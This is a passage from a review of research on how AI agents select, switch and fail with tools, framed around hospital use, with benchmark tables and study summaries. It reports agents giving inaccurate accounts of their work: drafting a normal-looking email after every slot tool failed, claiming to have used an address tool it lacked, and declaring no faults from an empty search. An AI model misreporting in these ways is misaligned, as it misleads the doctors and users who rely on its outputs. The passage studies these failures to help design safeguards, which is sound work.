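| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100.0% → 97.6% | 86.0% → 85.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.0% → 83.6% | 35.0% → 87.2% |

The instruction raised the average from 63.5% to 88.0% on questions that needed no tool, but four of the six models got worse on questions that did need one. GPT-OSS gained almost nothing from the instruction, and the share of trials in which it called the needed tool fell from 94.4% to 72.4%. A developer should therefore test the instruction on the model in question before adding it.

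Hospitals would also need to word the instruction differently. In the experiment, the questions without a suitable tool were about general knowledge, so answering from memory was safe. If an agent has no tool that can look up a patient's weight, telling it to answer from its own knowledge might encourage it to guess. The instruction could instead let the agent use general medical knowledge, but require it to take any fact about a patient from a tool result or say that the information is unavailable.

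### Removing surplus tools

The simplest remedy is to remove surplus tools. Iskandar and Gamez (2026) tried this in *Eta Given Delta* with two models on 25 software-repair tasks. In the first version, the agents could consult error logs, the developers' chat messages, and a system of tickets and specifications. The second version left out the chat and the ticket system, which Iskandar and Gamez expected to be of little use, and the third left out the logs as well.

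| Sources available | Tasks passed by GPT-5.3-Codex | Tasks passed by Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Logs, chat and tickets | 8 of 25 | 9 of 25 |
| Logs only | 9 of 25 | 9 of 25 |
| None | 6 of 25 | 5 of 25 |

Removing the chat and tickets made no real difference to the results, but it cut calls to these sources from 204 to 87 for GPT-5.3-Codex and from 104 to 43 for Gemini. The agents consulted the logs about as often as before, so they had been wasting effort on the surplus tools.

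Removing the logs led to three or four fewer passes. With only 25 tasks, this is weak evidence about the size of the effect, even though Iskandar and Gamez ran each set twice and report consistent results. The drop still illustrates the risk of removing a tool that turns out to be useful.

Permanently removing unneeded tools suits an agent with a narrow job. For an agent that serves a whole hospital, the program would have to change the list of visible tools from task to task, or even from step to step.

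### Filtering tools by the current step

Babu and Iyer propose a filter that shows the model only the tool it needs next. The filter relies on a short contract for each tool, which lists what the tool needs and what it produces. For example, suppose an agent has to calculate a patient's creatinine clearance, and its program already knows the patient's identifier and the date. Simplified contracts for tools like those at Keio University Hospital would look like this:

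| Tool | Needs | Produces |
|---|---|---|
| Basic information | Patient identifier | Age, sex, weight |
| Laboratory results | Patient identifier, date | Blood creatinine |
| Bacterial cultures | Patient identifier, date | Culture results |
| Calculator | Age, sex, weight, blood creatinine | Creatinine clearance |

Let *s* be the set of facts known so far. A tool can run if *s* contains all of its requirements *R* (*R* ⊆ *s*). After the tool runs, *s* becomes *s* ∪ *E*, where *E* is what the tool produces. The filter searches for the shortest sequence of tools that adds the goal to *s*, shows the model only the first tool in that sequence, and repeats the search after each call.

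In this example, the filter would show the basic information and laboratory tools one at a time, then the calculator. It would never show the bacterial cultures tool, which could run immediately but would not bring the agent closer to the goal.

With this filter, Babu and Iyer's models used about 90% fewer tokens and completed 99% of the office tasks, compared with 83% when they saw all 100 tools. The gain depended heavily on the model. Claude 3.5 Haiku's completion rate rose from 48% to 94%, while Claude Sonnet 4 had already completed every task with the full list, so the filter only made it cheaper to run.

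These results come from favourable conditions, in which the contracts were accurate, the simulated tools gave fixed outputs, and every task had a known goal. When only one tool is visible, the filter makes the choice and the model only fills in the inputs. The 99% therefore reflects the filter and its contracts more than the models' ability to choose. Showing every tool on the shortest path, about two on average, also gave 99%, so a developer could leave the model some choice without lowering performance much.

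Someone would also have to write and maintain the contracts at each hospital. For example, a contract copied from the description of Keio's basic information tool would list sex and date of birth, which access restrictions blocked there, so the filter would offer the calculator too early.

### When a filter hides a needed tool

If a filter hides a needed tool, the agent can't solve the task even though the hospital has the tools to do so. The agent might wrongly report that the hospital lacks the capability, or use the closest tool still on the list. Babu and Iyer instructed their models to choose exactly one visible tool, so a model that followed the instruction could not report that the right one was missing.

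Small filtering errors compound, as wrong choices do. If a filter keeps the needed tool at 99% of steps and its errors are independent, it will keep every needed tool in only 76% of tasks with 27 calls.

A filter can also score well on a test without being selective. Repantis and colleagues recommend comparing it with random selection. If *R* of *N* tools are suitable and the filter picks *K* at random, the chance of including at least one suitable tool is 1 − C(*N* − *R*, *K*) / C(*N*, *K*), where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. With 50 tools, five of them suitable, a random shortlist of 30 includes at least one suitable tool 99% of the time, and a random shortlist of five does so 42% of the time. A filter that succeeds 99% of the time with a shortlist of 30 therefore does about as well as random selection. Including one suitable tool is also not enough if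 the task needs several.

Babu and Iyer suggest starting with the short list and adding fallback or diagnostic tools if a call fails, the program is unsure what it knows, or the filter finds no path to the goal. A hospital could also let the agent search the full list of permitted tools before it reports that a capability is missing. The agent would then face the longer context and the lookalike tools only when the short list had failed.

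## Can an agent choose and switch between tools that do the same job?

Hospital C has three anomaly detectors that accept the same chest X-ray. The agent can pick the one most likely to be right about a particular case, and switch to another if that one fails.

To choose well, the agent needs information on each tool's strengths and weaknesses, such as which detector tends to miss small collapses of the lung. An average score in the tool's description doesn't provide this. To switch, the agent has to detect that a tool has failed, identify another that can do the step, and check that the replacement's output fits the rest of the plan.

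In one experiment, an agent trained to combine chest X-ray tools did better than any single tool. Most agents were much worse at switching tools when one failed, especially when the failed tool returned a plausible wrong answer instead of an error.

### What a second tool can add

Suppose two image tools answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a lung has collapsed. Tool A is right in 80% of cases, tool B in 75%, and their errors are independent.

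| Result | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Both tools right | 80% × 75% = 60% |
| Only A right | 80% × 25% = 20% |
| Only B right | 20% × 75% = 15% |
| Both tools wrong | 20% × 25% = 5% |

In 95% of cases, at least one tool is right. But an agent that picks a tool at random is right only 77.5% of the time, which is worse than always using tool A.

The choice matters only in the 35% of cases where the tools disagree. If the agent picks the correct tool in a fraction *q* of those cases, its overall accuracy is 60% + 35% × *q*. Always trusting A gives *q* = 20/35, or 57%, and an accuracy of 80%. An agent that picked the correct tool in three out of four disagreements would reach 86%, and one that always picked correctly would reach the maximum of 95%.

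In practice, two tools' errors are seldom independent. A blurred image can mislead both, and tools trained on the same mislabelled images may make the same mistakes. If B also gets wrong half the cases that A gets wrong, at least one tool is right on 90% of cases instead of 95%. If B gets all of them wrong, that share falls to 80% and B is useless as a second opinion, though it could still serve as a fallback when A is out of service.

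### Choosing between chest X-ray tools

Gan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Tool Failures*, studied this choice with six chest X-ray tools. Each tool takes an image and the name of a finding, such as an enlarged heart, and returns a score. Gan and colleagues define the Single-Oracle gap as

Δ = *R*(single) − *R*(oracle),

where *R*(single) is the average error of the best single tool and *R*(oracle) is the average error of an ideal selector that makes the best choice for each case. In the example above, the gap is 20% − 5% = 15 percentage points. It can't be negative, because an ideal selector could always choose the best single tool.

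Each of the six tools was right on some cases that all the others missed, and the share of cases with at least one right tool rose steadily as the researchers added tools. Part of that rise is due to chance. If six tools guessed yes or no at random, at least one would be right 98% of the time, but no agent could tell which guess to trust. The gap is therefore an upper limit on the possible gain, and a real agent may gain far less.

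Gan and colleagues chose tools with different designs and training data, so that the tools would fail on different cases. They then used reinforcement learning to train a small vision-language model (one that processes both images and text) to call the tools and weigh their answers. The model attempted each case 16 times, and training made it more likely to repeat attempts that earned more than the average reward.

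The main reward is 1 − (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the model's probability that the finding is present, and *y* is 1 if it is present and 0 if it is not. The model gains 0.1 if it is right when most of the tools it called are wrong, and loses 0.1 if it is wrong when most of them are right. A correctly formatted answer adds 0.1. For example, if most of the tools miss a pneumonia and the model gives it a probability of 0.8 in a correctly formatted answer, the total is 0.96 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.16. Training also included a higher share of cases where the tools disagreed than would occur naturally, because the model learns little about choosing between tools when they all give the same answer.

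The researchers trained the agent on two image collections, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, and tested it on six. The table shows accuracy on four of these and the average over all six.

| Method | CheXpert | MIMIC-CXR | VinDr-CXR | RSNA | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXagent alone | 78.6% | 80.8% | 50.2% | 49.2% | 64.0% |
| CheXzero alone | 76.3% | 74.6% | 90.4% | 68.3% | 74.7% |
| Best tool for each finding | 80.1% | 80.4% | 82.2% | 49.2% | 73.4% |
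| Majority vote, ties count as "no" | 76.6% | 77.4% | 93.4% | 74.5% | 77.6% |
| Trained agent | 85.9% | 81.0% | 93.5% | 77.2% | 82.2% |

On average, the trained agent beat the best single tool, CheXzero, by 7.5 points. A simple majority vote, which needs no training, beat CheXzero by 2.9 points, but its average fell to 70.9% when ties counted as "yes".

Always using the tool ranked best for each finding did worse on average than using CheXzero alone. On the RSNA pneumonia images, this rule scored the same as CheXagent, which suggests it had picked CheXagent for pneumonia. CheXagent was the most accurate single tool on both CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, but it was wrong about half the time on RSNA. A hospital that ranked its tools by results from elsewhere could make the same mistake.

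Accuracy can also overstate how well a tool performs when most findings are absent, because answering "no" is then usually right. On the F1 score, which balances missed findings against false alarms and has a maximum of 1, the trained agent improved on CheXzero only from 0.51 to 0.58.

Most of the gain came from the first few tools. Across three of the collections, average accuracy rose from 70.3% with one tool to 71.2% with two and 77.6% with three, then stayed between 77% and 78% with up to six. The third tool raised accuracy from 52.8% to 69.0% on ChestX-ray14, a collection from outside the training data, but lowered it from 81.7% to 77.9% on MIMIC-CXR. A hospital whose images closely resemble a tool's training data may therefore gain little from adding other tools.

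### When the reliable tool changes without notice

An agent that has chosen the right tool may later need to switch, because an update or a broken connection can make the tool unreliable without changing its name or description. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) tested how agents respond to this, using an idea from the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test in psychology. In that test, a person works out a hidden rule for sorting cards, and the examiner then changes the rule without warning.

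Ye had agents schedule meetings using three groups of tools, A, B and C, for finding a free slot. The tools all took the same inputs and differed only in their names and descriptions. Only one group worked at a time, and the other two returned a failure with no explanation. Group A worked through turn 15, and group B worked after that. After turn 40, each run split into three versions. B kept working in the first, A worked again in the second, and C worked for the first time in the third. Ye repeated this 16 times per model.

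A turn counted as complete if the agent called at least one working slot tool, used the supporting tools it needed and took no actions beyond what the user requested. The table shows the results for the 25 turns after the split.

| Model | Turns completed, B keeps working | Turns completed, A works again | Turns completed, C works for the first time | Share of slot calls that went to C in that version |
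|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 100% | 87% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94% | 75% | 66% | 40% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 100% | 99% | 60% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80% | 74% | 39% | 23% |

All four models did worst when the working group of tools was new. GPT-5.5 still completed most turns, but it also kept calling the failed groups. These extra calls waste little when the tools are calendar lookups, but they would matter more with slow or expensive image models.

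In one run, DeepSeek used only group A. At turn 41 its slot tools failed, and its reasoning included "All failed." It then took a time from a tool that compares time zones and drafted an email proposing it. The user would have received a normal-looking draft, although no slot search had succeeded.

Ye also told the models to reuse the tool that had last succeeded and to switch groups as soon as one failed. The main score in this test is the product of the shares of calls that went to the working group after each change, so 50% after each of two changes gives 0.25. With the instruction, GPT-5.5's average score rose from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek's from 0.38 to 0.74. MiMo's rose only from 0.13 to 0.15 and Gemini's from 0.25 to 0.32. An error message explaining that a tool was temporarily unavailable made almost no difference to GPT-5.5 or DeepSeek, though Ye tried this in only a few runs.

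Tool descriptions also affected how many tools a model called. In a separate test with five groups of cloud storage tools, GPT-5.5 called all five per turn when the descriptions presented them as parts of one service, but only about one when they were presented as rival providers that could each do the whole task. Hospitals could try labelling overlapping tools as alternatives, but three of the four models scored poorly in this test even with such labels, so labelling would not replace testing.

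### Recognising a failure without acting on it

An agent may recognise that a tool is useless and keep using it. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave agents a search tool that returned irrelevant paragraphs. When asked, all seven models called 97–100% of these results useless. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the models stopped searching and gave an answer on at most 7% of questions. On the rest, they usually kept searching until they ran out of steps.

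In another experiment, the agents also had a working backup search tool, which the prompt described as slower and more expensive. Two Qwen3 models switched to it after the first useless result. But by the fourth action, Qwen2.5-7B had switched on only 49% of questions and Llama-3.1-8B on 17%. Llama answered 5% of the questions correctly, compared with 50% when its usual search tool worked.

None of the models became noticeably more likely to switch as useless results accumulated. Zhang and colleagues then had the surrounding program disable the search tool after the model judged five results useless. With this rule, switching did depend on the evidence for the two models they report, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. The models in the backup experiment were fairly small, and stronger ones might need less help. Even so, a developer can put a switching rule in the program instead of relying on the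 model to follow an instruction.

### When the usual tool stops working

Switching is easier when the failure is obvious and another tool can directly replace the broken one. Sun and colleagues found that in the broken-tool cases of the Agent Planning Benchmark, three leading models switched to the substitute 76–78% of the time, and GPT-4o 42% of the time. These figures come from written plans, so they don't measure whether the task then succeeded.

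In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran the tools in a simulation of 400 tasks, such as booking travel and looking up share prices. They varied whether a fault was temporary or permanent, and whether the tool returned an error or a plausible wrong result. The table shows the average recovery rate of nine models when a prompt warned them that tools might fail.

| What the tool returns | Temporary fault | Permanent fault |
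|---|---|---|
| An error message | 81% | 38% |
| A plausible but wrong result | 28% | 18% |

An agent can recover from a temporary fault by trying again, but a permanent fault usually requires another route. In a quarter of the tasks no other route existed, and the correct response was to stop. Agents did best when one tool could directly replace another, and worse when they had to replace several connected steps.

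The warning made a large difference to some models. It raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's completion rate from 7% to 43% on tasks with a temporary wrong result, and from 9% to 34% on tasks with a permanent one. Larger models were not much better at recovering. Among the open-weight models, which anyone can download, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of about 18 points on tasks without faults, but only about 5 points in the recovery rate.

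Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *PlanBench-XL*, made the search for a substitute harder. Their agents had to find tools by searching a library of 1,665, and each of the 327 retail tasks required at least five different tools. The researchers blocked some of the tools an agent needed by replacing them in the search results with one of three kinds of decoy:

- A tool that returns an explicit error, such as a message that the service is unavailable.
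- A tool that returns a useless value without an error, such as "tuna" as the status of a refund.
- A similar tool with a different function, such as one that returns the status of an order instead of a refund.

Blocking always left at least one way to complete each task. GPT-5.4 completed 51.9% of tasks without blocking and about 30% when only one route was left. When that route was the longest one, it completed 11.4%. Tools that failed without an error hurt the performance of all four models in this comparison the most. The models sometimes passed these tools' false values on to other tools, which spread the mistake.

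Agents often failed even after finding a substitute. In failed runs with blocking, 71% of the agent's unhelpful calls came after it had already found a tool that would have advanced the task. It tended to use the tools it had found most recently, even when an earlier one was more useful. Liu and colleagues also told agents to keep exploring after a wrong answer, up to five times per task, but most models gained less than 5 points.

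These results suggest that agents will switch less reliably to an indirect route, such as outlining the organs and abnormalities before making a diagnosis, than to a tool that directly replaces the original.

### Retry, switch or stop

If faults occur at random, an agent that repeats every failed call may look skilful because some faults disappear by themselves. In *BENCH2ROBUST*, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) therefore fixed what each task required. In one scenario, the usual tool still worked if the agent tried again. In another, it stayed blocked and the agent had to switch to another tool. In the third, which they used only for training, nothing worked and the agent should hand over to a person.

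Each call to an unblocked tool also had a 40% chance of a fault, with at most five faults per task. Some faults produced errors, such as a timeout or a refused login. Others returned missing, outdated or slightly wrong data without warning. Chen and colleagues tested seven models on ten sets of tasks, mostly in customer service. Performance fell in 69 of the 70 combinations of model and task set, by up to 46.7 points. The exception came from a set of only 50 tasks, so it was probably due to chance.

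Chen and colleagues then tried two remedies on Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. One was a memory, which adds three kinds of information to the prompt:

- An estimate of how often tasks succeeded after a particular tool returned a particular error. If 3 of 10 earlier tasks succeeded, the estimate is about 30%. One more success raises it to 4 of 11, or 36%.
- A list of fallbacks, with notes on how their output differs. For example, one tool returns the details of a single order, while its substitute returns a summary of all the customer's orders.
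- Rules for recovery, such as retrying at least once and checking after a switch that the new result contains every required field.

The other remedy was reinforcement learning on 937 retail tasks. The agent received the full reward for completing a task, with a deduction if it took many steps. It received at most 30% of the reward for partial progress, and nothing if it made the same call four times. Training began with tasks where retrying worked, then added tasks that required switching, and finally some with no solution. The memory stayed in the prompt throughout training because the model rarely recovered without it, and so would have had few good examples to learn from.

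The table gives the share of 402 new retail tasks that the model completed. In the last column, the researchers added five alternative tools.

| Version of the agent | No faults | Faults, standard tools | Faults, alternative tools added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.3% | 20.1% | 31.9% |
| With memory | 65.3% | 36.9% | 43.6% |
| With training | 64.5% | 26.4% | 38.8% |
| With both | 63.9% | 40.8% | 45.5% |

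With the standard tools, the memory added 16.8 points, training added 6.3, and the two together added 20.7. Neither clearly changed performance when there were no faults. The memory may be easier to adopt because it requires no change to the model. In a test on all 1,339 retail tasks, the fallback list and the rules raised the completion rate by 10.5 points even without statistics from earlier runs, while the statistics alone added 1.7. A hospital could therefore write a first version of the memory by hand. The test did not separate the effects of the list and the rules.

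The memory worked best for visible faults. With it, the completion rate rose by 25 points on tasks with server errors but fell by 4.6 points on tasks where a tool returned a slightly wrong value. An instruction to switch tools after a failure can't help if the agent doesn't notice the failure.

These gains were smaller when faults were rarer. Chen and colleagues made faults far more common in their tests than they expect in practice. When 95% of calls worked normally, the two remedies together added 9.0 points, compared with 22.2 at the original fault rate.

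The simulation also assumes that a call never takes effect if it returns an error. In a hospital, a medication order might go through even if the confirmation times out. An agent that followed the rule to retry at least once could then place the order twice. Before repeating an order, the agent should check whether the first one is in the record.

### Substitutes validated on other patients

In Chen and colleagues' retail tests, the alternative tools search the same data in a different way, so a suitable substitute can find the same product or order. But two medical image models can give different answers about the same image, and each may work well only for certain patients or equipment.

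Based on Gan and colleagues' results, a hospital that normally uses CheXzero and falls back on CheXagent would see accuracy rise from 74.6% to 80.8% on images like those in MIMIC-CXR, but fall from 68.3% to 49.2% on images like those in the RSNA collection. Both tools accept the same image and return a score for the same finding, so neither an error message nor a format check would reveal the drop.

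A fallback list for clinical tools should therefore record the patients, image types and findings for which each tool has been validated, as well as which tools have matching inputs and outputs. Suppose the best detector at Hospital C goes out of service, and the next best, with a score of 0.75, also accepts chest X-rays. If its developers validated it only on adults, that score doesn't show that it works for a newborn in intensive care. The agent could use the substitute for an adult but should treat it as unavailable for the newborn, even though the tool would accept either image.

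## What does an agent do when no tool can do the job?

If the one detector left at Hospital C works only on adults and the patient is a newborn, the task can't be done there. The agent should name the missing capability, pass on any work it has finished and stop. Many models carry on instead. In one test, GPT-5 refused 75% of tasks after researchers took away a tool it needed, while a Qwen model refused 2%.

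Software can block some of the resulting mistakes, such as calls to tools that don't exist, but it can't easily block a valid call to the wrong tool. One research system lets the agent build the missing tool. This often worked in tests, but a tool that runs may still be unsafe for patients.

### Possible responses

A doctor at Hospital B asks for a report on a chest X-ray, but the hospital's only report generator handles CT scans. The agent could respond in several ways.

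| Response | What the doctor receives |
|---|---|
| Name the gap and stop | The detected abnormalities and the diagnosis, with a note that no tool at the site can generate a chest X-ray report |
| Refuse vaguely | A message that the agent cannot help with this request |
| Answer from memory | A report with stock phrases such as "heart size normal", although no tool measured the heart |
| Misuse a near match | A report that the CT generator produced from an X-ray |
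| Invent a tool or its output | A report that the agent attributes to a chest X-ray generator that does not exist |

A vague refusal does little direct harm, but the doctor can't tell whether to rephrase the request, try again later or ask a radiologist. The last three responses are more dangerous because each looks like a normal report. The doctor would have to read the log of tool calls to learn that no suitable tool produced it.

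Answering from memory is fine for general medical knowledge, such as what a pleural effusion is, but not for facts about this patient.

### Refusal when a needed tool is missing

*Benchmarking Failures in Tool-Augmented Language Models* (Treviño, Contant and colleagues, 2025) pointed out that many approaches to tool use assumed complete requests and a full set of working tools. Its benchmark, FAIL-TaLMs, uses 906 free web services, from games to finance. It contains 575 requests that a model can complete with these tools, and a second version of each in which a needed tool is missing. The researchers asked the models whether they had the right tools for each request.

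Six models were asked whether they had the tools they needed. When a tool was missing, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered "no" or "I don't know" 70% of the time, Llama 70B 36%, GPT-4o 6%, and the other three models 2–3%. When every tool was available, all six answered "yes" at least 94% of the time, so most of them answered "yes" almost regardless of which tools they had.

Recognising that a tool was missing did not help models complete more tasks. Claude passed 25% of the requests with a missing tool and GPT-4o passed 28%, compared with 67% and 68% when no tool was missing. GPT-4o also graded the answers, and it accepted 29% of its own when it had no tools. Some of those requests may not have needed a tool, or GPT-4o may have accepted unsupported answers.

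Treviño and colleagues also let the models ask a person for help. This raised pass rates when the request lacked a detail, but not when a tool was missing, even if a person could easily do the tool's work. This may be because most models didn't notice the tool was missing and so had little reason to ask.

In the Agent Planning Benchmark, Sun and colleagues took 100 solvable tasks and made them impossible by removing a needed tool, adding contradictory constraints, leaving out necessary information or withholding an image. They did not ask the model about the tools directly, so it had to refuse on its own initiative instead of writing a plan. The table gives refusal rates for eight of the 12 models.

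| Model | Tool removed | Contradictory constraints | Missing information |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75% | 80% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75% | 77% | 65% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 65% | 65% | 43% |
| InternVL3.5-241B | 38% | 75% | 39% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 78% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 72% | 19% |
| Qwen3VL-235B | 7% | 72% | 11% |
| Qwen3VL-30B | 2% | 61% | 10% |

All 12 models refused at least 60% of the contradictory tasks, so a general reluctance to refuse can't explain the low refusal rates for tasks with a missing tool. A contradiction is visible in the instructions, but to detect a missing tool, a model has to work out what the task needs and compare that with the list of available tools. Larger models were not consistently better at this. Qwen3VL-32B refused 29% of the tasks with a missing tool, while the larger Qwen3VL-235B refused 7%.

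Claude 3.5 Sonnet noticed most missing tools in the older test, yet Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused only 16% of these tasks. The models and tasks differ, but a missing tool may also be easier to notice when the question is directly about the tools.

In their radiology benchmark, Zheng and colleagues found that agents recognised an unsolvable task (unsolvability awareness) more often than they could specify what was missing (unsolvability grounding). A refusal rate therefore does not show whether an agent correctly identified what was missing.

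### Reasoning and tool hallucination

An agent that doesn't stop may invent the tool it lacks or the tool's output, which is called tool hallucination. Yin, Sha and colleagues measured this in *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) with SimpleToolHalluBench, which covers 296 tools for work such as web search, banking and health care. Each tool has two requests that a model can't answer correctly without it. In the no-tool test, the user names the tool but the model has no tools. In the distractor test, the user describes the task and the model has only an irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather.

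In one no-tool example, a user asked Qwen2.5-7B to use an address tool to find a restaurant. The model claimed to have used the tool and gave the address as "123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA".

Yin and colleagues compared standard models with versions that write out their reasoning before answering. The table shows the share of responses counted as hallucinations.

| Model | No tool, standard → reasoning | Distractor, standard → reasoning |
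|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 62.5% → 96.3% | 99.7% → 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.8% → 74.3% | 54.7% → 78.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 3.4% → 29.4% | 24.0% → 32.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.1% → 5.4% | 36.2% → 56.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 5.1% → 8.8% | 46.6% → 50.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 3.7% → 6.1% | 23.3% → 30.7% |
| DeepSeek-671B | 10.8% → 17.6% | 33.8% → 42.6% |
| Kimi-K2 | 1.0% → 4.4% | 15.5% → 21.3% |

The reasoning version did worse in all 16 comparisons, though some differences are tiny. Qwen3-8B's rise from 4.1% to 5.4% amounts to four requests.

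Every model also hallucinated more with a distractor tool than with no tools. The distractor test is closer to hospital conditions, because an agent there will nearly always have some tools. But the prompts and the wording of the requests also differed between the two tests, so the distractor may not be the only cause.

To test whether training for reasoning causes the problem, Yin and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B on tasks that require tools. They then tried two remedies on the version that had learned to reason first.

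| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Hallucinations, no tool | Hallucinations, distractor | Score on tool tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained without written reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained with written reasoning | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |
| Same, told not to use tools it lacks | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| Same, trained further to prefer honest answers | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

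In a separate experiment, training on school maths problems, which involved no tools, also raised the hallucination rates. Yin and colleagues conclude that the increase is linked to reasoning itself more than to reinforcement learning in general. Their experiment doesn't fully separate the two, because the model that reasoned also learned the tool tasks much better. All those tasks were solvable with the tools provided, so the model never earned a reward for stopping.

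The definition of hallucination was also broad, because the language model that judged the responses included direct answers and attempts to create the missing tool. In the distractor test, the prompt for reasoning models included an instruction to think and "then conduct function calling", which may have encouraged unsuitable calls. The evidence that reasoning versions stop less often is fairly consistent, but the rates don't measure how often a model invents a tool in ordinary use.

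### Checking calls against the tool registry

A program between the model and its tools can reject many invented calls before they run. It compares each call with the registry, which lists the tools at the site and the inputs that each one accepts. Iyer (2026), in *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents*, describes a check with four questions:

1. Does the registry contain a tool with this name?
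2. Does the tool accept every input in the call?
3. Does the call include every required input?
4. Does each value have the right type and fall within the allowed range or list?

If any answer is no, the program rejects the call. At Hospital B, the check would have these effects:

| What the agent does | Effect of the check |
|---|---|
| Calls a chest X-ray report generator that does not exist | Rejects the call, because the name is unknown |
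| Calls the CT generator with an invented "convert from X-ray" option | Rejects the call, because the tool has no such input |
| Calls the CT generator with a text description instead of an image | Rejects the call, because the input has the wrong type |
| Calls the CT generator with the X-ray image | Allows the call, because the input is an image |
| Writes an invented report without calling any tool | None, because there is no call to check |

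Iyer gave ten models prompts designed to provoke invalid calls. When the models wrote their calls as plain text for a program to interpret, they produced invalid calls on 13–57% of prompts, including 34 calls to invented tools. When the provider's software enforced the tool definitions, they made only three calls to invented tools, all from the two weakest models. A model with 675 billion parameters did about as badly on plain-text calls as one with 8 billion.

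The check rejected all 322 invalid calls in the two tests. Iyer acknowledges that this result follows from the method, because the same registry both identified the invalid calls and blocked them. The prompts were also adversarial, so the rates don't apply to everyday requests.

When Iyer merged tools from several MCP servers into one list, the models produced another 154 invalid calls. Some came from models that had made none with a single registry. Because tool names can repeat across servers, the check has to confirm which server the agent means.

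A hospital can make the check stricter so that it catches calls to unsuitable tools. If the CT generator's definition requires an image type and allows only "CT", the program will reject a call labelled "X-ray". The program should read the image type from the image file, because an agent could fill in "CT" to get the call accepted. To catch invented reports, the program would have to compare the agent's final answer with the tool results in the log.

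### Empty results

A call can pass the registry check even if it refers to something that does not exist. In *The Semantic Training Gap*, Chethan (2026) describes an agent that analysed quality data from a simulated factory. When a user asked about faults at the bonding station, the agent searched for "BOND-1". The station's identifier was "S4", so the search returned no rows. The agent reported excellent quality and no faults, although the bonding station had the highest fault rate on the line that week.

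In 72 calls across six simulated industries, the model (Qwen3-32B) invented 43% of the identifiers. It invented none when Chethan limited it to identifiers on the site's own list. The limit largely guarantees that result, and an agent could still choose the wrong identifier from the list. Chethan works for Siemens and tested only one model, but the example shows how an ordinary search can give false reassurance.

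A hospital agent could make the same mistake with a laboratory code. It might search for blood cultures under a code the hospital doesn't use, receive an empty list, and tell the doctor that the patient has no bloodstream infection. An empty list can have several causes, and a well-designed tool would return a different message for each.

| Cause of the empty result | More useful message |
|---|---|
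| The hospital uses another code | Unknown code, with a list of similar valid codes |
| Permissions block the data | The agent has no access to these results |
| The test took place elsewhere or at another time | No result in these records between these dates |
| Nobody did the test | The code is valid, but the patient has no such test on record |

The tool may not be able to distinguish the last two causes, because a record system cannot show what another hospital did. But none of the messages in the table means that the test was negative, since only a culture result can show that.

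Software can also check a call's assumptions before the search runs. Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026) did this for coding agents in *StateMirror*. Of the 120,801 past tool calls they examined, 8% relied on something false, such as a file that did not exist. When the agents recovered from a failed command, they took a median of three steps. They never successfully retried 30% of failed commands.

Before a call runs, StateMirror looks up the files and software components that the call refers to. In a test on 2,508 actions, 94% of its warnings were correct and, judging by its overall score, it caught about 72% of the invalid calls. Agents corrected at least 95% of the calls they were warned about. A clinical version could look up the patient identifier and laboratory code before each search, although nobody has shown that it would work as well on hospital records.

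### Missing data and medical ambiguity

Sometimes the tool works, the code is right and the record still can't answer the question. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CliniCARE-Bench*, tested whether agents recognise this. Their benchmark has 25 kinds of audit question, each applied to 30 patients from one academic medical centre. Agents can search the records, run calculations and read clinical guidelines. They must answer "yes", "no" or one of two kinds of "indeterminate":

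- *Lack of data* means that the record doesn't contain the evidence needed for a verdict, or that the agent cannot reliably establish it.
- *Medically ambiguous* means that the evidence is available but does not support a single defensible conclusion.

One question is whether a patient in intensive care developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours after a CT scan. The answer depends on blood creatinine, which rises when the kidneys work less well. An increase counts if creatinine reaches at least 0.3 mg/dL above the patient's baseline, or at least 1.5 times the baseline. For example, a patient with a baseline of 1.0 mg/dL would meet the first threshold at 1.3 mg/dL.

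| Creatinine in the 48 hours after the scan (mg/dL) | Correct verdict |
|---|---|
| 1.4 | Yes |
| 1.1 and 1.2 | No |
| 1.1 only | Lack of data, because a single value could miss the peak |
| No measurement | Lack of data |
| 1.4, but the patient is on long-term dialysis | Medically ambiguous, because the thresholds do not apply |

An agent can establish the injury from a single high value, but it can't rule the injury out from a single normal one. If it treated the two the same way, it would answer "no" too readily.

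The two indeterminate verdicts call for different follow-up. If data are missing, someone can look elsewhere or, if it is not too late, order a test. An ambiguous case needs an expert's judgement, and more searching may not help. A missing tool is a separate problem, because the evidence may be in the record but the agent can't retrieve it. CliniCARE-Bench mostly avoids this problem by giving agents a backup tool that can query the underlying database.

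A shorter article about the benchmark, also called *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and Xue, 2026), describes a patient with cirrhosis who became confused because of liver failure. Agents had to determine whether the record established what triggered the confusion and whether doctors had checked the other likely causes. The patient had stopped taking a medicine that prevents such episodes, a plausible trigger. But the patient also had fluid in the abdomen, and nobody had tested it for infection.

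The correct verdict was lack of data, but 13 of the 16 agents gave a firm answer, and 12 of those answered "yes". Seven agents ruled out infection using blood cultures, urine cultures and a chest X-ray, none of which tested the abdominal fluid.

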